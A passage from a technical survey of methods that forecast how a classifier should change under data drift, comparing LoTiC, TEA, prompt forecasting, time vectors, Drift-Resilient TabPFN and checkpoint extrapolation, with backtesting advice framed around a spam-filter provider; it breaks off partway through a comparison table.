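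On the news data, FreKoo++ beat the pooled classifier by 2.7 points even though there was little drift. The test period has about 6,600 articles, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the gain may not come from forecasting, because FreKoo++ also smooths the weights across periods, which could reduce noise even if nothing were changing. Using the smoothed weights for period $T$ unchanged in period $T+1$ would separate the two effects, but Yu and colleagues' ablations don't include that test.

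A provider with a short history should also compare the number of values a method has to fit with the amount of data available. FreKoo++ uses 32 waves and compresses the weights to 32 numbers, so its formula has 2,112 adjustable values. Twelve months of compressed weights provide only 384 numbers to fit them, and even the 35 training periods of the irregular crescents provide only 1,120. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the penalties and the training procedure. Kumagai and Iwata's model with three lags has four coefficients per word, and twelve months give nine equations to fit them.

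## Forecasting updates to large pretrained models

A provider can also build its filter on a pretrained language model, which someone else has trained on a large amount of text. Such a model splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so new spellings cause less trouble than they do for a filter that uses word counts. The provider then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on labelled mail. But even a small pretrained model has tens of millions of parameters, and forecasting all of them takes a lot of computation.

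### Why full forecasts don't scale

The usual way to make fine-tuning cheaper is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). It leaves each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_t = W_{\text{pre}} + B_t A_t$$

Here $B_t$ has $r$ columns and $A_t$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has 12,288.

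Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapters make the earlier forecasting methods practical. They used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, and trained about 225,000 parameters on top of it. They applied DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo to the adapter instead of the whole model, and compared them with their own method, LoTiC ("low-rank time-varying core").

| Method | Parameters trained | Multiple of the adapter | Training time | Error on rotating crescents |
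|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 0.225 million | 1 | 10 s | 18.5% |
| DRAIN | 116 million | 514 | 165 s | 21.4% |
| Koodos | 466 million | 2,069 | 580 s | 11.9% |
| FreKoo | 697 million | 3,096 | 150 s | 11.8% |
| LoTiC | 0.226 million | 1.01 | 82 s | 0.6% |

Most of the extra parameters belong to the networks that compress and rebuild the adapter. The encoder in Koodos takes all 225,000 of the adapter's numbers as input, and its first layer has 1,024 units, so that layer alone has 230 million parameters. The decoder has about as many.

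These networks grow with the adapter. For Qwen3, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the adapter has 1.6 million parameters and the same two layers would need 3.3 billion. Training those layers with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps about four numbers per parameter in memory, would take around 53 GB. The graphics cards in these tests had 48 GB, and all three earlier methods ran out of memory on every model larger than 86 million parameters. For the largest model, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, the two layers would be bigger than the model.

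Separately trained adapters can also represent the same update with different matrices. For example, changing the sign of both $B_t$ and $A_t$ leaves their product unchanged. If training finds $(B, A)$ in one month and $(-B, -A)$ in the next, straight-line extrapolation gives $(-3B, -3A)$ for the third. The forecast update is then nine times too large, although the update was the same in the first two months.

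### LoTiC: fixed bases and a small core

LoTiC uses the same two thin matrices for every period and puts a small square matrix between them:

$$W_t = W_{\text{pre}} + B F_t A$$

Only the core $F_t$ changes over time. With rank 8 it has 64 entries for each adapted matrix. The bases $B$ and $A$ determine which changes to the model are possible, and the core determines how much of each one to apply in a given month. As a procedure:

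1. Freeze the pretrained model and choose which of its weight matrices to adapt.
2. Choose a rule that gives the core for any period.
3. Fit $B$, $A$ and the rule together, so that the model with update $B F_t A$ classifies the labelled data from each source period $t$ well.
4. Calculate the core for the target period from the rule and use the resulting model.

The fixed bases remove the sign problem above, because every core is now in the same coordinates. They also restrict the model, because representing fifteen separate rank-8 adapters exactly could require bases with up to 120 columns, and LoTiC's have only eight. Cai and colleagues prove that monthly adapters stay close to fixed bases if training tends to shrink the parts of them outside those bases, but they don't check this condition on a trained model.

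They offer three rules for the core:

**Flow.** The core is $F_t = e^{tW}$, where training learns the matrix $W$. This is the linear equation from Koodos, applied to a much smaller object, so the core can rotate. It can also follow a straight line, as in this example with rank 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & m \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad F_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & mt \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

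The flow rule also has Koodos's risk of exponential growth in long forecasts, and one of the tests below forecasts 22 periods ahead.

A recurrent network processes the periods one at a time, as in DRAIN, but here it produces only the core. This suits changes that depend on what came before.

**Time-to-core.** A small network takes the date and returns the core. It accepts any date, but the formula does not determine how the core changes after the last observed date.

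### How well LoTiC forecasts

Cai and colleagues compared LoTiC with eight baselines on six data sets, using models with 66 million to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. LoTiC performed best in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and model. Cai and colleagues ran all of the tests themselves, including those of the baselines, and modified the earlier methods to work with adapters.

The rotating crescents had 15 training periods and five test periods, each turned 18 degrees from the one before. LoTiC's error was 0.6% with DistilBERT, 2.4% with Qwen3 and 0.9% with LLaMA-3, while the latest classifier's was about 13% with each. The flow rule can represent a rotation exactly, so this test suits it well. Koodos was accurate one period ahead, but then its boundary stopped turning. It did much better on similar crescents when forecasting a small network trained from scratch, so the size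 of the adapter probably explains part of its 11.9% error here. On rotated digits, LoTiC's error was 8.6% and 7.3% with two sizes of image model, compared with 20.0% and 16.6% for the pooled classifier.

The natural data were yearbook portraits, news headlines to sort into 11 topics, and titles of arXiv papers to sort into 172 subjects. The portraits from 1930 to 1969 were used for training and those from 1970 to 2013 for testing. The test years were 2016 to 2018 for the headlines and 2017 to 2022 for the paper titles.

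| Data and model size (error) | Pooled | Updated each period | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, 86 million | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Yearbook, 0.3 billion | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| Headlines, 66 million | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Headlines, 0.6 billion | 30.7% | 31.8% | 27.9% |
| Headlines, 8 billion | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
| Paper titles, 66 million | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Paper titles, 0.6 billion | 53.2% | 54.5% | 48.4% |
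| Paper titles, 8 billion | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

LoTiC's gains on portraits are large. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it leads by only 0.3 points on headlines, about the sampling error for 24,397 headlines, and does worse on paper titles than ordinary fine-tuning period by period. In a sixth test, the models wrote the next sentence of a news story. Compared with pooled training, LoTiC raised the score for overlap with the real sentence from 11.4 to 13.0 with Qwen3 and from 12.2 to 14.3 with LLaMA-3.

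The training data for these pretrained models probably included text from the test years, since Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, years after the last headline in the test. This affects every method in the comparison, so it doesn't necessarily favour LoTiC. But a provider's pretrained model can't have been trained on next month's mail, and these results don't measure how a forecast performs when the pretrained model is out of date too.

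The choice of rule matters a lot. On the portraits with the smaller image model, the flow rule had an error of 9.3%, time-to-core 11.5% and the recurrent rule 12.9%. Updating the classifier each period gave 11.7%, so time-to-core did about as well and the recurrent rule did worse. Letting $B_t$ or $A_t$ change over time, with no core, gave errors of 33% to 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. The rank of the adapter mattered much less. On the crescents with DistilBERT, the error stayed near 1% for ranks from 4 to 512.

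Cai and colleagues don't test a version of LoTiC that keeps the last core, $F_T$, for all later periods. That comparison would be useful because part of LoTiC's gain may come from learning one set of bases from all periods, which could help even without a forecast.

### Averaging one model per period

Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA) uses a forecast to choose among past models. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, train one version of the model, an "expert", for each source period and average their weights:

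1. Train a pooled model on all source periods.
2. Fine-tune it on the last period, then on the one before, and so on back to the first. A penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier training. The average of several snapshots from each period is that period's expert.
3. Subtract the pooled model's weights from each expert's, and find the few directions in which the experts differ most (principal component analysis). Each expert becomes a point with a few coordinates.
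4. Forecast each coordinate for the target date with ARIMA, a standard time-series model.
5. Calculate the distance $d_i$ from each expert to the forecast point, and average the experts with weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(d_{\max} - d_i)^q}{\sum_j (d_{\max} - d_j)^q}$$

A larger $q$ puts more of the weight on the experts closest to the forecast. Suppose three experts have coordinates 1, 2 and 3, and the forecast is 4. With $q = 1$, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the averaged model is at 2.67. With $q = 5$, it is at 2.97. As with AdaGraph, the average can't go past the last expert, however strong the trend.

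Averaging reduces the random errors of individual experts, but it also includes experts from periods unlike the future. Liu and colleagues' formula balances these two effects. It also relies on the experts having similar weights, so training starts from a common model and penalises large changes.

On seven data sets, TEA averaged 75.8% accuracy in later periods, compared with 72.7% for the pooled classifier, and took about a third longer to train. Averaging the same experts with equal weights gave 74.6%, so the forecast contributed a little over one percentage point. Reversing the order of the weights, so that the most distant experts counted most, reduced the average to 70.1%.

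Liu and colleagues also shuffled the source periods, which removes any trend. On yearbook portraits, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.5%, compared with 88.5% for the pooled classifier. Nearly all the gain on that data set therefore came from something other than the order of the periods. The order mattered more on satellite images, where accuracy was 62.5% in the right order, 60.9% after shuffling and 59.8% for the pooled classifier.

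Cai and colleagues tested TEA separately, using adapters. With the smallest language model, TEA had a higher error than the pooled classifier on headlines (30.1% against 29.2%) and a lower one on paper titles (53.4% against 54.1%). On portraits with the smaller image model, its error was also slightly higher than pooling's (14.4% against 13.8%). Fine-tuning only adapters may have reduced the benefit, but TEA's advantage over pooling clearly depends on how the provider sets it up.

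### Forecasting a prompt

A prompt in this setting is a short list of learned numbers that goes in front of the input. Hosseini, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization*, forecast the prompt and leave the rest of the network alone. They first train a network on all source periods and freeze it, then learn a separate prompt $P_t$ for each period. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns to produce a prompt for each period from the prompts of earlier ones:

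$$\hat P_t = g(P_1, \dots, P_{t-1})$$

The training loss measures how well the frozen network classifies period $t$ with $\hat P_t$, so $\hat P_t$ doesn't have to match $P_t$. The network also receives a general prompt that is the same in every period. For the target period, the provider calculates $\hat P_{T+1}$ and puts both prompts in front of each message.

On electricity demand, the error was 10.6%, compared with 22.5% for the same network without prompts and 12.7% for DRAIN. ATTEMPT, a prompt method that doesn't model time, had an error of 12.3%, so most of the gain may come from using prompts at all. In an ablation, the error was 14.9% with only the general prompt, 14.7% with only the forecast prompt, and 10.6% with both, which makes the forecast's contribution harder to judge. Replacing the forecast prompt with a second fixed prompt would have been a useful control.

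On news popularity, prompt forecasting had an error of 32.7%, compared with 33.6% without prompts. On the crescents, its error was 8.1%, much higher than DRAIN's 3.2%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that two input features give the frozen network too little to learn from.

The method's main advantage is its small size. On cryptocurrency prices, it had 94,000 parameters and trained in 12 minutes, while the most accurate version of DRAIN had 254 million and took 47 minutes. Their errors were nearly the same in all three test months.

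The frozen network in these tests was small and trained only on the source data, so the tests don't show how well the method works on large pretrained models. Cai and colleagues tried a later version on such models. On rotated digits, it was about one point better than pooling. On paper titles with Qwen3, its error was 52.0%, compared with 53.2% for pooling. With all three language models, it was worse than pooling on the crescents.

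### Time vectors and the data they use

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of the T5 language model on text from single years and months. A time vector is the change in weights that results:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Vectors from neighbouring years were more alike than those from distant years, and models generally did better on years whose vectors resembled their own. Models trained on one month of news also did slightly better than expected on the same calendar month in other years. These patterns suggest that the weights change with some regularity, but the methods Nylund and colleagues build on them use data a forecaster wouldn't have.

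One method averages the vectors for the first and last years to classify text from the years between. In a test that predicted political affiliation from tweets, the first-year and last-year models had F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70 on the middle years, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the two vectors equally gave a score of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on data from the year being classified. A provider could use this method for a past period with no labelled data, but it needs labelled data from after that period, so it can't produce a filter for next month.

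The second method updates a labelled model from year $j$ to a later year $k$:

$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1 \tau_j + \big(\alpha_2 \tau_k^{\text{LM}} - \alpha_3 \tau_j^{\text{LM}}\big)$$

The vectors marked LM come from fine-tuning on unlabelled text, and one of them uses text from year $k$ itself, so the method is domain adaptation. Nylund and colleagues also tried 324 combinations of the three coefficients on each target year and reported the best. Choosing the best combination requires labels from that year, which makes the gains look larger than a provider could expect. The gains generally grew with the distance between the years, but the smallest model had none on political affiliation. Changing only $\alpha_1$ sometimes helped too, although that adds no information about the new year.

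Averaging the vectors of all years worked badly. On political affiliation, the averaged model scored 0.61 across the years, compared with 0.71 for the best single-year model and 0.79 for one trained on all the data. TEA's experts all start from a pooled model and stay close to it, which is probably why averaging works better there.

A provider could use time vectors for a true forecast by continuing the change from $\tau_{T-1}$ to $\tau_T$. Nylund and colleagues don't test this extrapolation, and the next section gives evidence against it.

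### A network trained on simulated drift

For small tables of data, a provider can use a network that has already learned to forecast. A prior-fitted network takes an entire labelled table as input, together with new rows, and predicts the labels of the new rows in one pass. Its parameters stay fixed. It learns to do this beforehand from millions of artificial tables. As *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) explains, it approximates a Bayesian prediction:

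$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the labelled table and $\theta$ is a process that could have generated it. The prediction averages over all such processes, with more weight on those that explain the table well. The simulator that produces the artificial tables determines which processes are possible and how common each one is.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on about 31 million simulated tables whose data drift over time. Each table comes from a random causal model, a network in which some variables influence others. A second random network takes the time as input and changes the strength of a few of these influences. Depending on where the inputs, the label and the changing influences are in the causal network, the drift can affect the inputs, the class proportions or the rule relating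 the inputs to the label. To use the trained model, the provider supplies its labelled rows with their dates, and a new row with a future date.

The forecast therefore depends on how often the simulator produces each kind of drift. For example, the rule alternated for twelve months, which coin tosses would do with a probability of 1 in 2,048. If half of the simulated histories alternate and half are random, the correct Bayesian prediction is a 99.98% probability that the rule will switch again. If only one history in a million alternates and the rest are random, that probability falls to 50.1%.

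Helli and colleagues tested the network on 8 artificial and 10 real data sets, with no data from the test periods:

| Score in later periods | Artificial: best baseline | Artificial: Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real: best baseline | Real: Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

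On the real data, the gain in AUC is far smaller than its margin of error of 0.01. The improvement in calibration is more convincing. It means the predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies, which matters to a provider that blocks mail only above a 91% probability of spam. Helli and colleagues suggest that real drift is more complex and harder to extrapolate than simulated drift, and that the artificial data sets drift more strongly.

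Training and prediction took about 11 seconds per data set, without any tuning. But computing time grows with the square of the number of rows, so the network suits small tables, and a provider would have to summarise its mail in a modest number of rows and columns. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that nobody can inspect or edit the network's assumptions about an individual feature. For instance, a provider that knows one word's frequency follows the calendar can't give the network that information directly.

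*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) proposes a model that adapts to time and aims to extrapolate to unseen periods. *StreamTab* (2026), which predicts links in a network of interactions, keeps a general table model frozen and regularly replaces its labelled examples with the most recent ones. Like a classifier trained on the latest data, it doesn't forecast drift, but it needs no retraining.

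### What each method stores, trains and assumes

| Method | What the provider stores | What it trains | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoTiC | The pretrained model, one adapter and the rule for the core | The adapter and the rule, on all periods together | All changes fit within the same small bases, and the core follows the chosen rule |
| TEA | One set of weights per period, then a single average | A pooled model and a short fine-tuning for each period | The future resembles some mixture of past periods |
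| Prompt forecasting | A frozen network, one prompt per period and a small generator | The prompts and the generator | Prompts can express the drift and change predictably |
| Time vectors, for a later year | Vectors for the labelled task and for unlabelled text | One fine-tuning for each vector | Unlabelled text from the target year is available |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | The ready-made network and the labelled table | Nothing | Real drift resembles the simulated drift, and the table is small |

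Storage can determine which method is practical for a large model. At two bytes per parameter, twelve full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model need 192 GB. LoTiC's trained parameters for the same model need about 19 MB at four bytes each. TEA can also work with adapters, as it did in Cai and colleagues' tests.

Before trying any of these, the provider should train a pooled model and fine-tune it briefly on the latest month. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned on the last period had an average accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 72.7% for pooling and 75.8% for the full method. Fine-tuning gave nearly half of the full method's gain over pooling, with no forecast and only one extra round of training.

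## Testing a forecast on past periods and against simple baselines

The provider can backtest a forecasting method by treating an earlier month as the present, without waiting for next month's mail. With labelled mail from months 1 to 8, it can build a forecast classifier using only months 1 to 4, then count the classifier's errors on months 5 to 8. A backtest can show that there was never a usable pattern, which is common on natural data, though not that a pattern is about to stop.

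### The backtest as a procedure

1. Sort the labelled mail by date and divide it into months.
2. Choose a cut-off month $c$ and hide everything after it. This includes anything calculated from later mail, such as the list of words that the filter counts.
3. Tune the method on months 1 to $c$ only. For each candidate setting, build a forecast from months 1 to $c-1$, score it on month $c$, and keep the best setting.
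4. Refit the method with that setting on months 1 to $c$.
5. Forecast the following months and record the error separately for each horizon.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every baseline, with as much tuning as the forecast received.
7. Move the cut-off forward by one month and start again from step 2.

With eight months and a longest horizon of three, the provider uses the data as follows:

| Cut-off | Train while tuning | Tune on | Refit on | Score 1 month ahead | Score 2 months ahead | Score 3 months ahead |
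|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 1–3 | 4 | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Month 5 | 1–4 | 5 | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Month 6 | 1–5 | 6 | 1–6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Month 7 | 1–6 | 7 | 1–7 | 8 | – | – |

For the real forecast, the provider then tunes on month 8, refits on all eight months and predicts month 9.

The table's nine scores come from only four months of mail. Month 7 counts three times, so one unusual event in that month would affect a third of the scores. The tuning here also uses forecasts only one month ahead. If the filter has to run for three months without retraining, the provider should tune it by forecasting month $c$ from months 1 to $c-3$. With a cut-off at month 4, that leaves only month 1 for training, and a single month can't show a trend. Testing long horizons therefore requires a longer history.

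The baselines should include the latest classifier, the classifier updated every month, the pooled classifier, and a pooled classifier fine-tuned on the latest month. Another useful baseline is the forecasting method without its forecast. The provider fits the method as usual but uses its classifier for month $c$ in all later months. Everything else is the same, so any difference between this baseline and the full method comes from the extrapolation.

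### A small example with the share of spam

Suppose spam makes up 20%, 23%, 27%, 29%, 34%, 36%, 35% and 34% of the mail in months 1 to 8. The provider forecasts the next share by starting from the last one and adding none, half or all of the average past step. At each cut-off, it uses the step that would have worked best for the month that has just ended. The errors are in percentage points:

| Cut-off | Share next month | Step chosen | Error of the forecast | Error of the last value | Error with the best step in hindsight |
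|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 34% | half | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Month 5 | 36% | full | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Month 6 | 35% | half | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Month 7 | 34% | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | | 2.15 | 2.25 | 1.06 |

The properly tuned forecast is only 0.1 points better than the last value. If the provider chose each step by looking at the month it was about to score, the error would appear half as large, but the whole improvement would come from information that isn't available when the forecast is made.

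The example also shows why one cut-off isn't enough. A provider who tested only at month 4 would conclude that forecasting improves the result by 1.5 points, but testing only at month 6 would suggest that it worsens the result by 1.6. Even four cut-offs are few. If the two methods are equally good and never tie, and the comparisons are independent, the forecast has a 6% chance of winning all four by luck. With eight comparisons, the chance of winning them all falls to 0.4%.

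### Mistakes that flatter a forecast

The most basic mistake is to score a classifier on a random sample of the same months it was trained on. Suppose a coin toss decides the labelling rule each month, and a mail filter learns a separate rule for every month. It correctly labels every message in a held-out random tenth of the mail, because it was trained on other messages from the same months. In a new month it has no rule to apply, so it is right half the time.

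Tuning on future data is harder to spot than training on it, because a paper can keep future examples out of training and still use them to choose a setting. Nylund and colleagues did this with time vectors when they picked the best of 324 combinations for each target year. Cai and colleagues avoided it with LoTiC by choosing all settings on validation data from the observed periods and always reporting the last version of the model, whatever its error on future data.

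Each of LoTiC's data sets has only one cut-off, however. All the results on yearbook portraits depend on 1969 being the last year of training, and repeating the training with three random seeds doesn't change that. Kumagai and Iwata's test on electricity demand also used a single cut-off. The forecast beat every baseline in nine of ten periods, but all ten periods followed the same cut-off, so this is much weaker evidence than nine wins from ten separate forecasts.

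A weak baseline can make a small gain look large. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the portraits, TEA was 96.0% accurate, 7.5 points better than the pooled classifier. But the expert for the last source period scored 95.4% by itself, so TEA beat that stronger baseline by only about 0.6 points.

An average over several horizons can be too high for some of them and too low for others. On rotated digits, the pooled classifier tested by Liu and colleagues averaged 92.1% accuracy over three test periods, but it scored 98.2% in the first and 83.9% in its worst. TEA's lead was 0.5 points in the first period and 4.9 points in the worst. A provider who retrains every month would gain only the half point, while one who can't retrain for three months would care most about the 4.9 points.

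### Random splits on tables of data

Random splits are common even when the data have dates. *TabReD* (2024) presents a benchmark of eight industrial data sets, from areas such as finance and food delivery, each split by time into training, validation and test parts. It compares many methods for tabular data, and their ranking differs significantly from the ranking under random splits. A provider who relies on a randomly split benchmark may therefore pick a method that is not the best for later data.

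A result in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) seems to contradict this. Cai and Ye kept the later test data of *TabReD* and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Choosing validation examples at random gave better results on the future test data than using the most recent examples. Methods that predict from similar stored examples gained the most, and the ranking of methods moved back towards the usual one.

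Cai and Ye traced the effect to two causes. One is training lag. If the most recent months are used only for validation, the model never learns from the data most like the test period. To measure this, they kept the validation and test sets fixed and varied only the gap between training and test. The other cause is a biased validation set, whose distance from the training data doesn't match the distance between training and test data. The order of the training and validation data mattered little. Random splitting was less stable than splitting by time, so they designed a time-based split that performs about as well as random splitting and varies less.

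This doesn't justify a random split for the final score, which in these tests always came from later data. It does support step 4 of the procedure above, because refitting on months 1 to $c$ removes the training lag. (For a neural network that uses the validation set to decide when to stop training, the provider can reuse the number of training steps.)

A forecast classifier still needs to be tuned on validation data from a later period than its training data. In the spam example, the choice to tune was how far to extrapolate the share of spam beyond the last observed month. Validation examples drawn at random from past months don't test extrapolation, so they favour a method that fits the past well over one that extrapolates well.

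Cai and Ye also give the models the date, encoded as a set of learned waves and a trend, and report that this further improved the models. They left Drift-Resilient TabPFN out of their comparison because it depends on one architecture and takes a lot of compute to run.

### Wild-Time, and what it found in 2022

Much of the natural data in these tests comes from Wild-Time, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022. Wild-Time includes the yearbook portraits, the HuffPost headlines, the arXiv paper titles and FMoW, a set of satellite images that a classifier sorts by land use. Its main protocol, Eval-Fix, uses a single cut-off. A second protocol, Eval-Stream, moves the cut-off forward as in the table above.

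On Wild-Time, performance fell by an average of 20% between data from the training periods and later data, and no method available at the time closed the gap. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because Koodos, FreKoo, TEA and LoTiC all came later. Cai and Ye object that Wild-Time treats its periods as separate domains and so ignores the continuity of time.

### A large test of extrapolating saved weights

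Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked whether a provider can improve on its latest model with nothing but the saved versions, or checkpoints, from earlier periods. They fine-tuned a model on each period in turn, starting from the previous checkpoint, and saved the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_t$. They then compared the latest checkpoint with three ways of adjusting it:

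- **Averaging** takes the mean of the past checkpoints.
- **Downscaling** multiplies all the latest weights by a number between 0 and 1, giving $\alpha\theta_t$.
- **Taylor extrapolation** continues the most recent change, giving $\theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$.

With $\alpha = 1$, the extrapolation is the same as continuing the change between Nylund and colleagues' last two time vectors, because the pretrained weights cancel out.

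Madaan and colleagues chose $\alpha$ with data available at the time. At period $t$, they applied each candidate to the checkpoints up to $t-1$, scored the result on validation data from period $t$, and used the best value for the real forecast. They repeated this at every cut-off and tested each model on the next $H$ periods. If $M_{t,t+k}$ is the accuracy $k$ periods after cut-off $t$, and there are $N$ cut-offs, the two main scores are

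$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{t}\sum_{k=1}^{H} M_{t,t+k}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \min_{1 \le k \le H} M_{t,t+k}$$

The four classification tasks came from Wild-Time. The models were a small image network for the portraits, DistilBERT for headlines and paper titles, and DenseNet-121 for satellite images. The horizon was ten years for portraits, three for headlines and six for the other two. The average accuracies were:

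| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled classifier | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Latest classifier, updated each period | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Downscaling | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| Averaging | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Taylor extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

The updated classifier was best or within random variation of the best on all four tasks. Extrapolation was worse than both simple baselines on every task, by 20 points on the satellite images. The paper also reports a worst-case score of 14.7% for extrapolation on those images, which can't be right because it is higher than the average. Invariant risk minimisation and GroupDRO, which are designed to find rules that hold in every period, did worse than pooling on all four tasks.

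The candidate values for $\alpha$ ranged from −1 to 1, and values near 0 would have left the latest model almost unchanged, so sensible tuning should have prevented most of these losses. It may have failed to do so because it tested forecasts one period ahead, while the scores cover up to ten years.

The tests on news text used monthly data from 2012 to 2016 and two versions of the T5 language model, with 70 million and 770 million parameters. The two tasks were modelling the text of news articles and summarising them. The main measure was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice between eight equally likely tokens.

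A summarisation model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity than one updated every month, so drift clearly mattered here. But averaging and extrapolation didn't reduce the effect of drift. In a test with the smaller model over the next two years, the latest checkpoint had a perplexity of 7.58, the downscaled one 7.56 and the extrapolated one 9.27.

Downscaling the weights was the only method that didn't make the news models worse. The best factor was about 0.957 for the small model and 0.988 for the large one. Madaan and colleagues found that the weights grew from month to month with repeated fine-tuning, but not when each month's model started again from the pretrained weights. Downscaling partly reverses this growth.

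The provider's logistic filter shows why downscaling can improve perplexity without improving accuracy. If a message has a score of 3, multiplying all the weights by 0.957 lowers the score to 2.87 and the probability of spam from 95.3% to 94.6%. No score changes sign, so the filter makes the same decisions at a 50% threshold. The probabilities only move closer to 50%, which reduces the loss if they were too extreme before. Neural networks aren't this simple, and the classification tests can't confirm the explanation. On those tasks, Madaan and colleagues report that $\alpha = 1$ was consistently best, which for downscaling means no change to the model. Downscaling doesn't forecast anything, because it uses neither the date nor the direction of drift.

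### Why the best step was sometimes backwards

To check whether poor tuning had caused extrapolation to fail, Madaan and colleagues broke their own rule and used future data to choose $\alpha$ on the summarisation task. The best value varied from month to month. It was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so that the best adjustment was a step back towards the previous checkpoint.

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose the ideal value of a weight moves by $m$ per month, and each fitted checkpoint misses it by an independent error of variance $u^2$. If the provider extrapolates with step $\alpha$ to predict the weight $k$ months ahead, the mean squared error is

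$$(k-\alpha)^2 m^2 + \big[(1+\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\big]u^2$$

The first part is the movement that the forecast misses, and the rest is fitting error that the extrapolation amplifies. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best step:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{k\,m^2 - u^2}{m^2 + 2u^2}$$

One month ahead, the best step is 0.5 if the monthly movement is twice the typical fitting error, and 0 if the two are equal. If there is no movement, the best step is −0.5, which gives the average of the last two checkpoints. We would therefore expect a negative best step if the checkpoints contain more noise than trend.

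The negative values are more informative than the finding that values are below 1. One month ahead, the formula never gives a value above 1, even for a perfectly steady trend. If this test also used the range from −1 to 1 described in the paper's appendix, that range would also have ruled out larger values.

Extrapolating from two checkpoints is also the noisiest way to follow a trend. A full step has an error variance of $5u^2$, while a straight line fitted to ten months has $0.47u^2$. Madaan and colleagues partly addressed this by learning one typical change from the whole sequence of checkpoints. In another version, they also let the step grow with the horizon. Both versions still did worse than the latest model.

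Starting each period's training from the previous checkpoint was necessary for extrapolation to work well, but not sufficient. It made the weights change smoothly over time and improved every method compared with starting from the pretrained model each time. In an artificial regression problem whose true weights followed a cubic curve, extrapolation worked well for a linear model but not for a small neural network, which can represent the same function with many different weights.

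### Why LoTiC reports gains

LoTiC's results look much better, with first place in 14 of 15 comparisons. The two papers test different things, so they don't contradict each other.

The methods differ mainly in what they can learn from. Madaan and colleagues gave theirs a fixed series of checkpoints and no past data, so if the checkpoints' weights followed an irregular path, the methods had to extrapolate it. LoTiC learns from the labelled data of all source periods together, so training can find weights that both classify well and follow its rule.

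Madaan and colleagues considered learned, non-linear dynamics of this general kind but ruled them out as impractical for two reasons. First, the networks needed to predict the weights grow with the size of the model. LoTiC largely avoids this problem by forecasting only a small core. Second, public data sets often have only about ten yearly snapshots, too few to learn how millions of weights change. LoTiC has fewer values to forecast, but it still has just as few snapshots to learn from.

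In Cai and colleagues' tests, LoTiC had 15 source periods for the rotating data, 20 for the portraits, 10 for the paper titles and 4 for the headlines. Its gains were large on the rotations and portraits, and smaller on the titles and headlines. The number of periods can't fully explain this difference, because the rotations also follow a regular pattern that LoTiC's rule can represent exactly. But four yearly points are a poor basis for any trend, so much of the small gain on headlines may come from training on all years together.

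Results on averaging also seem to conflict. Averaging hurt performance in Madaan and colleagues' tests, but an equal average of the experts in TEA, Liu and colleagues' method, did slightly better than the last expert. The likely reason is the same as for time vectors. TEA's experts stay close to one pooled model, while checkpoints from years of successive updates can lie much further apart.

For the provider, the 2025 study is good evidence against extrapolating from old checkpoints, but much weaker evidence against a method that learns from all the old mail. That method needs its own backtest.

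### The same data with different baselines

All three papers used DistilBERT on the headlines and paper titles, so we can compare their baselines as well as their forecasts. The table shows error rates, and the adjusted models are LoTiC, TEA and Taylor extrapolation.

| Paper | HuffPost: pooled / updated / adjusted | arXiv: pooled / updated / adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 29.2% / 29.1% / 28.4% | 54.1% / 56.9% / 51.8% |
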